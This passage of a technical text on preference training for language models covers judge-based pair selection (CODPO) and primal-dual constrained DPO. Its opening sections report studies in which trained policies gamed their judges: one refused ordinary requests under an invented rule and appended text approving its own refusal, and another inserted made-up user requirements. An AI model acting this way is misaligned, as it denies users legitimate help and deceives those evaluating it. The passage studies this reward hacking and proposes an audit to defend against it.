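| Reasoning, 4B, trained on gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained on gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

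The judge with the highest agreement in the table still led to reward hacking. The two 4B reasoning judges differ by less than one point but produced opposite results.

The scores clearly favoured reasoning judges, but Liu and colleagues also read the responses and found that the Llama policy they had trained against the 4B reasoning judge was refusing ordinary requests. It cited an invented rule that banned the request, then added a passage approving of its own refusal, formatted as if the response had already ended. The researchers found this strategy throughout the 100 or so outputs they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against such tricks, and rewording the instructions several times didn't help.

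The same policy also fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1, scoring 89.6% on the creative writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. That put an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. The researchers also trained a policy with a judge that compares two responses, which is closer to how preference pairs work. This policy learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and then meet them. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's real requirements and mark the other response down.

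So the reasoning judges were better substitutes for the gold judge, but they shared a weakness with it that the policies learned to exploit. Using a second language model to check the first gives less protection than it seems to. CGPO's false refusal judge might have caught the refusals, since it checks for one specific fault, but Liu and colleagues didn't try such a judge, and text written to deceive one model might have deceived it too. Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Hosting them took 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy.

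### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

The deceptive strategy took time to appear. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policy had to stumble on the trick before training could reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this idea into a prediction. A policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces and that the judge sometimes accepts, so they multiply the two rates:

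$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

A pattern's exposure, $Npf$, is the expected number of rewarded examples of it per training step, where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly passes. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A pattern that makes up only 0.3% of responses but passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. Training should favour the first pattern, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

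Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems, with judges that compare the policy's answer to a correct one. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 known kinds of empty response, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be right. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced such responses on its own only 19 times in about 175,000 samples. The researchers therefore first trained it to produce them in a short round of fine-tuning, at rates they could vary independently of the judges' flaws.

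Policies learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of them, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, one more common and the other more readily accepted, and exposure correctly predicted which would spread first each time.

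As in the Meta study, a judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict how well it resisted exploitation. Fine-tuning one judge raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in only one. Size was also a poor predictor. A specialised judge with half a billion parameters accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, while a recent general model with 35 billion parameters accepted one of them on about 85%.

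Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO judges each response relative to the rest of its group, so a trick that passes has more influence on the policy when few honest attempts succeed. In these runs, it pushed the policy about 2.6 times as hard on hard problems as on easy ones. Hard problems seem likely to favour exploitation in CODPO too, but for a different reason. If every honest attempt fails and a trick passes, the trick is the only candidate for the preferred response, however low its reward score. On an easy problem, it would also have to outscore the honest answers that passed.

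Fixing one flaw at a time delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps. When the researchers added a rule that blocked the winning pattern, another pattern took over. Exposure predicts only the first pattern to spread. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first, and the judge accepted the second more often.

These results come from one small policy, runs of 300 steps and patterns that the researchers planted themselves. An exposure audit can rank the weaknesses a developer has thought to look for, but it doesn't find new ones, such as the invented rules in the Meta study, which nobody had anticipated.

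### A procedure for testing a judge

No published procedure covers pass-or-fail judges for CODPO specifically. The two studies and the arithmetic above suggest the following one.

1. Sample responses from the policy that training will start from, on the prompts that training will use, and have people label each one as a pass or a failure. Run the judge with exactly the template and settings that it will have in training.

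2. Work out the false failures and false passes separately. If 90% of the responses are good, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate. About 400 good responses are enough to measure a false failure rate of 5% to within roughly two percentage points. Look at the errors by length, language and format as well, because a judge that fails 5% of responses overall may be failing every response of one kind.

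3. Run all the judges for a type of prompt together on the good responses and count how many survive. This gives the combined loss without assuming that errors are independent.

4. Write responses that should never pass and record how often the judge passes each type. They should include empty answers, needless refusals, claims of success without any work, and text addressed to the judge. Lyu and colleagues tried each of their patterns on 471 problems.

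5. Count how often the starting policy produces each type on hard prompts, and calculate the exposures. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one of their training runs. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate is probably below 0.075%. Even if the judge always passed it, its exposure would then be under 0.2, about a tenth of the lowest level at which a pattern took off in their main runs. That is less comforting for a long run. The winning patterns had collected at least 234 rewards before they took off, and at 0.2 per step that takes around 1,200 steps, which is how long Liu and colleagues trained.

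6. Fix the weakness with the highest exposure, using a program if one can do the job, and then repeat the audit, since another weakness will now be at the top. Check the false failures again too, because a stricter judge may reject more good responses.

7. Do a short trial run on hard prompts and have people read the responses that the judge passes, including some with the highest reward scores. In the Meta study, reading the responses revealed what two strong language-model judges had missed. The same reading has to continue during the full run, because the policy will go on producing responses that nobody tested the judge on.

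## Turning sampled responses into a training update

After the judges pass or fail every response to a prompt, CODPO updates the policy using only two of the responses. The judges determine which responses can be preferred, and the reward model picks among those.

### One update, step by step

In the method that Xu and colleagues describe, an update goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample $K$ responses to each one from the current policy.
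2. Run all the judges for that type of prompt on every response.
3. Split the responses to each prompt into a group $P$ that passed every judge and a group $F$ that failed at least one.
4. Take the passing response with the highest reward as the preferred response $y^+$, and the failing response with the lowest reward as the rejected response $y^-$:

$$y^+ = \arg\max_{y \in P} r(x,y), \qquad y^- = \arg\min_{y \in F} r(x,y)$$

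5. If no response passes, skip the prompt. If every response passes, reject the one with the lowest reward.
6. Change the policy's parameters to lower this loss, averaged over the pairs in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(y^+) - \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(y^-)\big) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair. The second part, the likelihood term, keeps the preferred response likely. It is the average log-probability of that response's tokens, where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is a weight the developer sets. The next update uses new responses sampled from the updated policy. Xu and colleagues don't report the values of $K$, $\beta$ or $\alpha$ they used for CODPO.

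Anyone implementing the method from the paper has to correct two slips. The first is in the pseudocode, which combines the judges' results with a logical OR instead of AND, so a response passes if any one judge passes it. With seven judges and an independent 80% chance of passing each one, only about one response in 78,000 would fail. The next lines of the pseudocode put responses labelled 1 in the passing group, so the OR can't be explained by judges returning 1 for a failure.

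The second error is that the printed update has the wrong sign for the loss as the paper defines it. Code that copied both would make the preferred response less likely. With the loss written as above, each step should follow the negative gradient.

### A wrong answer with the higher score

The judges come first because the reward model can score a wrong answer above a right one. An example in the appendix to the CGPO paper asks for the simplified value of $9 \cdot \frac{12}{7} \cdot \frac{-35}{36}$, which is −15. The reward model scored the correct response 4.59 and a response that lost the minus sign and answered 15 at 4.75.

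Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.16 means a 54% chance that a person would prefer the wrong answer, so the reward model barely separates the two. But if these were the only two samples and reward alone chose the pair, the wrong answer would become the preferred response and the right one the rejected response. The maths judge fails the wrong answer, so CODPO trains on the pair in the opposite order. (This assumes that the judge accepts "So, the final answer is -15", which doesn't quite follow the wording that the prompt asked for.)

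More samples make the choice less obvious. Responses A and B in this table come from the paper, while C and D are invented.

| Response | Final answer | Maths judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (from the paper) | 15 | fail | 4.75 |
| B (from the paper) | −15 | pass | 4.59 |
| C (invented) | −15 | pass | 3.20 |
| D (invented) | −5/3 | fail | 2.10 |

Ranking by reward alone would put A above D, which would teach the policy to drop the minus sign. CODPO trains the policy to prefer B to D. That pair is sound, but it leaves out A, the mistake that the reward model is most likely to encourage. CODPO rejects the highest-scoring failure only when it is the only failure in the group. If half of the policy's responses pass, that happens in about 29% of groups of four that contain both passes and failures.

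A developer could instead reject the highest-scoring failure, which would pair B with A and target the missing minus sign directly. However, a failing response with a high reward is more likely to be a good response that the judge wrongly failed. A and B also share most of their working, so an update that makes A less likely could make B less likely too. Xu and colleagues don't compare the two rules.

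### Keeping the preferred response likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. In the earlier worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of $+2$ and $-3$ gave a loss of 0.474. Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-6$ give the same loss, although the policy gives the preferred response only 37% of the probability it had under the reference policy.

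*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability must go to other responses. The paper calls displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite. In the maths example, displacement would be benign if probability moved from B to another correct solution, and catastrophic if it moved to A. Catastrophic displacement can occur even when training uses a single prompt and one-token responses.

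The likelihood term directly raises the probability of the preferred response. If that response has 150 tokens and a log-probability of −45, and $\alpha = 1$, the term adds 0.3 to the loss.

At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO part raises the log-probability of $y^+$ with a weight of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. For a 150-token response, the likelihood term adds $1/150$, or about 0.007. Without the division by length it would add 1, and training would mostly consist of imitating the preferred responses. The DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows, while the likelihood weight stays the same, so the likelihood term is stronger beyond a margin of about 2.6. The likelihood term also has a larger weight for shorter responses. For a preferred response of 15 tokens, its weight is 0.067, which exceeds the DPO weight from the beginning.

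The term doesn't guarantee that the preferred response stays likely, because training against a similar rejected response can still outweigh the term's effect. The term also reinforces any bad response that the judges wrongly passed.

Adding a likelihood term for the winning response predates CODPO. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (April 2024) added one to the DPO loss and built pairs according to whether the final answer was correct. *AIPO* (2024) used the length-normalised form of the term to offset falling log-probabilities over several rounds of training. Developers can also add the term to ordinary DPO in the TRL library with the `rpo_alpha` setting, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows. The guide argues that a reasoning model must learn to write correct solutions as well as to tell them from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues don't report a CODPO run without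 the term, so it isn't clear how much it contributes there.

### What a single pair leaves out

Reducing $K$ judged responses to one ordered pair discards a lot of information, including which judge a response failed. Suppose one response breaks a ban on commas and has a reward of 2, while another contains dangerous instructions and has a reward of 5. CODPO rejects the one with the commas. The loss is also the same whether the rejected response failed one judge or all of them. A developer who cares more about some requirements could reject the most serious failure first and use the reward only to break ties.

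The update also doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap. If the log-ratios are equal, a preferred response that wins by 0.01 produces the same update as one that wins by 8. This weakens the connection between DPO and the RLHF objective. Suppose people compare two responses many times and choose the first 54% of the time. The DPO loss over these choices is lowest when the margin is $\log(0.54/0.46) = 0.16$, which is the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model. If a fixed rule always prefers the first response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. How far the policy moves then depends on the length of training and the learning rate as well as $\beta$.

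Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a more general result. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses in the training pairs, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A response's reward therefore has an effect only through how often the response appears on each side of a pair. In the maths example, CODPO can never prefer response A, because A fails the judge, and it will occasionally reject A, so the formula gives A a probability of zero. This is only mildly reassuring, because the formula describes the end point of training on fixed distributions, with the two halves of each pair drawn independently. CODPO's distributions change with the policy, and a run of a few hundred updates may do little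 to make a mistake less likely if CODPO seldom rejects it.

By contrast, Liu and Yan's CoDPO, the similarly named method for stored pairs, first calculates the differences in score and cost within each pair. It uses ordinary DPO if the preferred responses' average cost is no higher than the rejected responses'.

CODPO also does not train on the other $K-2$ responses. If two responses pass and two fail, they could form four pairs of a passing and a failing response, but CODPO uses only one. With 16 samples per prompt, the policy learns from two, or an eighth of the responses the developer generates and judges.

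### When every response passes

If all the responses pass the judges, the reward model's scores alone determine the pair, so any error in them directly affects training. Suppose four solutions to the maths problem all reach −15. If the reward model gives its highest score to a padded solution and its lowest to a short, clear one, CODPO makes the short one less likely. A padded response can also be preferred when some responses fail, because the reward model's scores still determine which passing response is preferred, but the rejected response has then at least failed a judge.

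How often this happens depends on the pass rate. The table assumes four samples per prompt, each with the same independent chance of passing.

| Chance that a response passes | None pass: prompt skipped | Some pass: judges and reward choose | All pass: reward alone chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 21% | 39% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 59% | 41% |
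| 95% | under 0.1% | 19% | 81% |

As the policy gets better at meeting the requirements, more prompts fall into the lower rows of the table. When 95% of responses pass, the reward model alone determines about four pairs in five. Training therefore becomes more exposed to the reward model's errors.

For maths prompts, a developer could also skip groups in which every response passes. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* has much the same effect. Its reward depends on whether the answer is correct, and a preferred response must have a higher reward than the rejected one, so four correct answers produce no pair. The drawback is that the policy stops learning to explain its solutions more clearly. Skipping these groups makes less sense in general chat, where the developer wants a higher reward once a response has met the requirements.

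If all the sampled responses are identical, the DPO term has no effect, because the preferred and rejected responses are the same text. The likelihood term still raises the probability of that text, so a policy that already tends to give the same response does so even more.

### When no response passes

Hard prompts have the opposite problem, because often none of the sampled responses pass. With seven independent requirements, each met 80% of the time, the joint pass rate is $0.8^7$, or about 21%. Four samples then include at least one passing response 61% of the time, and CODPO skips the other 39% of prompts. The CGPO experiments used a batch size of 1,024. If that were the number of prompts, and all of them were this hard, about 400 would contribute nothing to each update.

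Like the judges' errors, failures to meet the requirements are rarely independent, so the joint pass rate could be anywhere from zero to 80%. Prompts also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a joint pass rate of 40% and the other half 2%, which again averages 21%. At least one of four samples would pass for 87% of the easier prompts but only 8% of the harder ones. CODPO would then skip more than half of all prompts, and about 92% of the training pairs would come from the easier half.

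Skipping a prompt also leaves the policy's failures on it uncorrected. If all four replies to a dangerous request are unsafe, CODPO doesn't make any of them less likely. The prompts on which the policy behaves worst can therefore have the least effect on it. Updates on other prompts may still help, since they change the same network.

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples per prompt. At a joint pass rate of 21%, eight samples include at least one pass about 85% of the time, and 16 samples do so about 98% of the time. Xu and colleagues note that tasks needing more exploration usually need more responses per prompt. But if only 1% of responses pass, it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one that does.

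Another option when all the new responses fail is to use the baseline response as the preferred one, provided it passes the judges. CGPO already keeps a baseline for each prompt to calculate its calibrated reward, and this is sometimes a good answer from an existing dataset. The pair would then be partly offline, and the baseline might be too unlike the policy's own responses for the policy to learn much from it. Ranking the failed responses by how many judges they passed would also produce a pair, but the preferred response would still break a rule, and the likelihood term would reinforce that response.

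### Extreme pairs and random pairs

CODPO picks responses from the ends of the reward scale, and some theory supports this. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that favouring pairs with large reward margins can make DPO converge faster, though faster convergence doesn't always produce a better model.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward responses. Taking more samples did not steadily improve scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. They then took 200 samples per prompt and tried all 21 pairings of seven reward levels. The best results came from rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean reward instead of the lowest-reward response.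 This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate to 48.2%, about three percentage points higher than pairing the highest- and lowest-reward responses. Those pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests overfitting.

This matters for CODPO if a developer raises $K$ to help with hard prompts, because pairs on the easy prompts then become more extreme. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five samples is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below. Xiao and colleagues suggest taking the preferred response from all the samples and the rejected one from a random five. Performance under this rule improved with more samples, up to a point. CODPO could use the same rule when every response passes, although their experiments had no judges and used responses sampled before training.

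Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred response matters more than that of the rejected one. Better preferred responses consistently improved performance, while varying the quality of the rejected responses made little difference when the preferred ones stayed fixed. This seems to conflict with a result from Xiao and colleagues, whose Llama model fell from 48.2% to 34.6% when the preferred response stayed the same and the rejected one was nearly as good. The two findings are compatible if the rejected response only has to be clearly worse than the preferred one. If the reward model ranks the passing responses correctly, CODPO's rule chooses the preferred response well, because it takes the best response that passed.

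*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether active selection beats choosing pairs at random in online DPO. The active method first chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap between the two responses' log-ratios. Both methods had the same labelling budget. The researchers trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters for 625 steps, with three random seeds per setting.

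Active selection did not consistently produce a higher win rate against the starting model than random selection. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, a Qwen3 model trained on random pairs won 85% of comparisons, and one trained on actively selected pairs won 66%. Each cycle of sampling and updating also took about 20 times as long with active selection (181 seconds) as with random selection (9 seconds).

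Active selection helped most in runs that were prone to collapse. In one harmlessness setting, a small Gemma model trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points on standard capability tests, with very large differences between seeds, while active selection left its score almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues also describe a Gemma run in which the average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing by step 500, although the win rate had risen above 70%. But active selection wasn't reliably safer. On general instruction following, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

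The study didn't test CODPO's rule, which solves a different problem. Active selection tries to save labels by choosing pairs before anyone labels them, whereas CODPO judges and scores every response first, so picking the extremes adds almost no work. Still, the result is a good reason for developers to try a random baseline, which could pair the highest-reward passing response with a random failure. In the maths example, this would reject the response with the missing minus sign half the time, while CODPO's rule never rejects it in that group.

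## Holding an average limit with an adjustable penalty

CODPO has no setting for an acceptable failure rate, because it can reject any response that fails a judge. A limit on the average cost allows some failures. Most methods enforce such a limit by penalising the policy for cost and adjusting the penalty during training until the average meets the limit.

### Updating the multiplier

For one cost with a limit of $d$, these methods combine the objective and the limit in a single expression:

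$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda \big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it can't be negative. If $\lambda$ is fixed, this is the weighted sum from earlier, since $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy under the current $\lambda$. The second measures the average cost $\hat c$ of the policy's responses and changes the multiplier in proportion to the excess over the limit, with a step size $\eta$:

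$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat c - d)\big)$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and the average cost is 0.4 above the limit. The multiplier rises to $1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. Each unit of cost now carries a larger penalty, and after more training the policy's average cost is 0.2 below the limit. The multiplier then falls to $1.2 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1.1$. It settles when the average cost equals the limit, or at zero if the policy meets the limit without any penalty. This is a primal-dual method, with the policy as the primal variable and the multiplier as the dual variable.

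In the earlier example of a safe and an unsafe reply, with $\beta = 0.1$, a multiplier of 0.52 held unsafe replies to 10%. The update can reach that value automatically. If the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0.3, half of the replies are unsafe. With a step size of 0.5, and the policy fully retrained each time, $\lambda$ moves to 0.50 and then 0.51, and the unsafe share falls to 11.9% and then 10.9%. With a step size of 4, the first update overshoots to 1.9, and the unsafe share then keeps swinging between almost zero and about 30%.

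The final multiplier is also roughly the rate at which the best achievable objective (reward minus the KL penalty) increases as the limit is raised. In this example, raising the limit from 10% to 11% would increase the objective by about $0.52 \times 0.01$, or 0.005.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this approach to language models. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because weighing one against the other confused them. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, then adjusted the multiplier during reinforcement learning. After three rounds of training, human evaluators rated their version of Alpaca-7B as both more helpful and less harmful. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO but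 still needed the reward and cost models.

### Using two sets of preferences in one DPO loss

PD-DPO, the primal-dual DPO method of Wei and colleagues, does not train a separate reward or cost model. It starts from two stored sets of response pairs, one in which people have marked the more helpful response and one in which they have marked the response with the higher cost.

Pooling the two sets of judgements wouldn't work, because the pooled preferences wouldn't depend on $\lambda$. Suppose response A has a reward 1 higher than response B, and a cost 2 higher. Then $r - \lambda c$ is 0.5 higher for A when $\lambda = 0.25$, but 1 higher for B when $\lambda = 1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of people asked about helpfulness choose A, while 88% of those asked about cost say that A is worse. If the pool contains equal numbers of both judgements, A wins 42.5% of them, whatever $\lambda$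 is. DPO would then mildly favour B, when it should favour A for $\lambda = 0.25$ and favour B more strongly for $\lambda = 1$. The standard DPO derivation assumes that people's choices reflect the quantity being maximised, which here is $r - \lambda c$, but each person judged only helpfulness or only cost.

Wei and colleagues therefore rearrange the formula. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the best policy for $r - \lambda c$. By the same closed form as in DPO,

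$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi_\lambda}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Solving for the cost gives

$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(r(x,y) - \beta\, h_{\pi_\lambda}(y) - \beta \log Z(x)\Big)$$

Now take a pair from the cost data, with a higher-cost response $y_{\text{hi}}$ and a lower-cost response $y_{\text{lo}}$, and write $\Delta$ for the value at $y_{\text{hi}}$ minus the value at $y_{\text{lo}}$. The normaliser cancels, as in DPO, and the probability of the recorded judgement becomes

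$$P(y_{\text{hi}} \text{ costs more}) = \sigma(\Delta c) = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big(\Delta r - \beta\, \Delta h_{\pi_\lambda}\big)\Big)$$

The reward gap $\Delta r$ is still unknown. To get it, the method first trains a policy $\pi_r$ on the helpfulness pairs with ordinary DPO. That policy's log-ratios imply a reward gap of $\beta\, \Delta h_{\pi_r}$. Substituting this, and putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi_\lambda$, gives the loss:

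$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{\lambda}\big(\Delta h_{\pi_r} - \Delta h_{\pi_\theta}\big)\Big)$$

In the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap of 1 corresponds to $\Delta h_{\pi_r} = 10$. For $\lambda = 0.25$, the best policy has a log-ratio gap of $+5$, and the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.4 \times (10 - 5) = 2$. For $\lambda = 1$, the best gap is $-10$, and the expression is $0.1 \times (10 + 10) = 2$. Both values equal the true cost gap, so the same cost data can train a policy for any positive $\lambda$.

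The reference policy appears in both log-ratios and cancels, leaving ordinary DPO with $\pi_r$ as the reference, the lower-cost response as the preferred one, and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Wei and colleagues contrast their loss with that of an earlier method, SACPO, which also applies DPO with the reward-trained policy as its reference. For a fixed $\lambda$, the two losses seem to be the same. The main difference is that SACPO needs the right multiplier in advance, whereas PD-DPO can adjust it during training.

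To adjust the penalty, PD-DPO needs an estimate of the current policy's average cost. The offline version uses responses that the reference policy generated and people labelled as safe or unsafe. It weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. This estimate gets less reliable as the current policy moves away from the reference policy. A response with a log-ratio of $+5$ has a weight of about 148, so a few labels can determine the result. If the policy has learned a harmful behaviour that doesn't appear in the labelled set, the estimate misses it.

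### The online version

The online version, O-PD-DPO, collects new data in each round:

1. Calculate an exploration bonus for every response, which is larger where the data contain fewer relevant comparisons.
2. Train the reward policy on all the helpfulness pairs collected so far, including the bonuses in the loss.
3. Train the trade-off policy on all the cost pairs, again with bonuses.
4. Sample responses from this new policy, have each labelled several times as high-cost or low-cost, and update $\lambda$ from the estimated average.
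5. Sample another batch of prompts. For each one, pair a response from the new policy with one from a fixed baseline policy, collect a helpfulness judgement and a cost judgement, and add them to the data.

Step 4 measures cost on the policy's own responses, so it needs no reweighting. The bonuses raise the estimated reward of unfamiliar responses and lower their estimated cost. If one of these responses turns out to be harmful, the new labels correct the estimate. The bonuses may therefore steer the policy towards harmful responses early in training, which is a reason not to collect the data from real users.

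CODPO uses each pair for one update, whereas O-PD-DPO keeps every pair and trains two policies on the growing dataset in each round.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wei and colleagues prove bounds on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one and how far its average cost exceeds the limit. For the offline version, both bounds depend on how well the stored pairs cover the responses that matter. The online version removes this dependence. With enough rounds, comparisons and labels, both errors can become arbitrarily small.

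The theorems rely on Slater's condition (that some policy meets the limit with room to spare), which keeps the multiplier finite. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives an upper bound on the best multiplier. For any policy that meets the limit with room to spare, the bound is the difference between the best objective achievable without the limit and that policy's objective, divided by the spare room. In the two-reply example, a policy that is always safe gives a bound of about 3, while the best multiplier is actually 0.52. If the limit drops from 10% to 1%, the bound rises to about 30, and at a limit of zero there is no bound.

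Wei and colleagues also assume finite sets of prompts and responses, and their error bounds grow with the number of combinations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible responses of 20 tokens. The number of new comparisons per round is also a problem. Wei and colleagues tested the online version in a simulation with 5,000 rounds. For those settings, the algorithm's formula gives about 84 billion comparisons per round, but they used 24.

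The guarantee also applies to an equally weighted mixture of the policies from every round. To use it as stated, a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each response. Most developers deploy only the last version, which may be worse than the mixture. If half the versions give unsafe replies 20% of the time and the others never do, the mixture meets a 10% limit, but the last version may not. Achiam and colleagues made a similar point about primal-dual methods in 2017. Their own method recalculates the multipliers from scratch at every update, so that each intermediate policy should meet the limit.

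### Tests on language models

Wei and colleagues tested PD-DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using about 27,000 training pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They scored the responses with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. In the table, harmlessness is the average cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better in every column. SafeDPO, an earlier method, reorders preference pairs by safety.

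| Method | Llama 3 8B: harmlessness | Llama 3 8B: helpfulness | Qwen2.5 7B: harmlessness | Qwen2.5 7B: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| SACPO | −0.2 | −1.4 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| PD-DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, $\lambda = 3$ | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

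PD-DPO with $\lambda = 3$ was about as harmless as SafeDPO and more helpful. PD-IPO, a related method from the same paper, had the strongest results. It doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, and it maximises the probability that people find a response more helpful than one from the reference policy while limiting the probability that they find it more harmful.

The comparison with SACPO is harder to interpret. SACPO's settings correspond to $\lambda = 4$, so with the same loss it should have been at least as harmless as PD-DPO with $\lambda = 3$, but on Llama 3 it was far worse. One possible reason is that SACPO's batches were four times as large on each GPU, so it would have made about a quarter as many updates in a single pass through the data. The size of PD-DPO's lead may therefore depend more on training settings than on the method. Each result also comes from a single training run,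 and the paper's confidence intervals cover only variation between test prompts.

Every PD-DPO and PD-IPO result in the table uses a fixed multiplier. The researchers tested adjustable ones only on Alpaca-7B. For PD-DPO, they took the model they had already trained with $\lambda = 2$ and trained it for 20 more steps, using 1,024 stored examples with safety labels to estimate the cost. The multiplier rose while the estimated cost was above the limit and then fell, as intended. This took less than an hour and improved on the fixed-multiplier results.

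Changing the limit had a large effect:

| Limit used in training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 12.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.20 | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| 1.24 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| 1.28 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 1.40 | 0.8 | 8.1 |

The limit is a useful control, but its value doesn't predict the measured average cost. With a limit of 1.20, the evaluation model measured an average cost of −10.1. The training estimate and the evaluation model evidently use different scales, so a developer would have to find the right limit by trial and error.

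The researchers also varied the highest value the multiplier could take, from 5 to 30, and got identical scores. They conclude that the method doesn't depend on a good guess for this cap. But the multiplier never reached 5 in any run, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the cap is too low.

None of these experiments used the online versions. Wei and colleagues tested O-PD-DPO only in a simulation with 30 prompts and 10 possible responses to each, so there is no evidence yet that it works on a language model. The stored data left out the best acceptable responses. Across 20 runs, the offline method never found them, while the online method did and still met the limit. They leave a neural-network version to future work because it would need a way to approximate the exploration bonuses.

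### Why the updates can oscillate

The policy and the multiplier each respond to the other's last position, so both can keep overshooting. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a standard problem. In its simplest form, one number $u$ tries to increase the product $uv$ while another number $v$ tries to decrease it, and the solution is $u = v = 0$. With a step size of $\alpha$, the simultaneous updates are

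$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \alpha u$$

Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times its starting value. If the two numbers are updated alternately instead of simultaneously, they circle the solution without getting closer. In alignment, the KL penalty dampens this motion, which is why small steps worked in the two-reply example. But the KL penalty acts only on the policy, and Li and colleagues point out that ordinary primal-dual methods generally have guarantees only for an average over the whole run.

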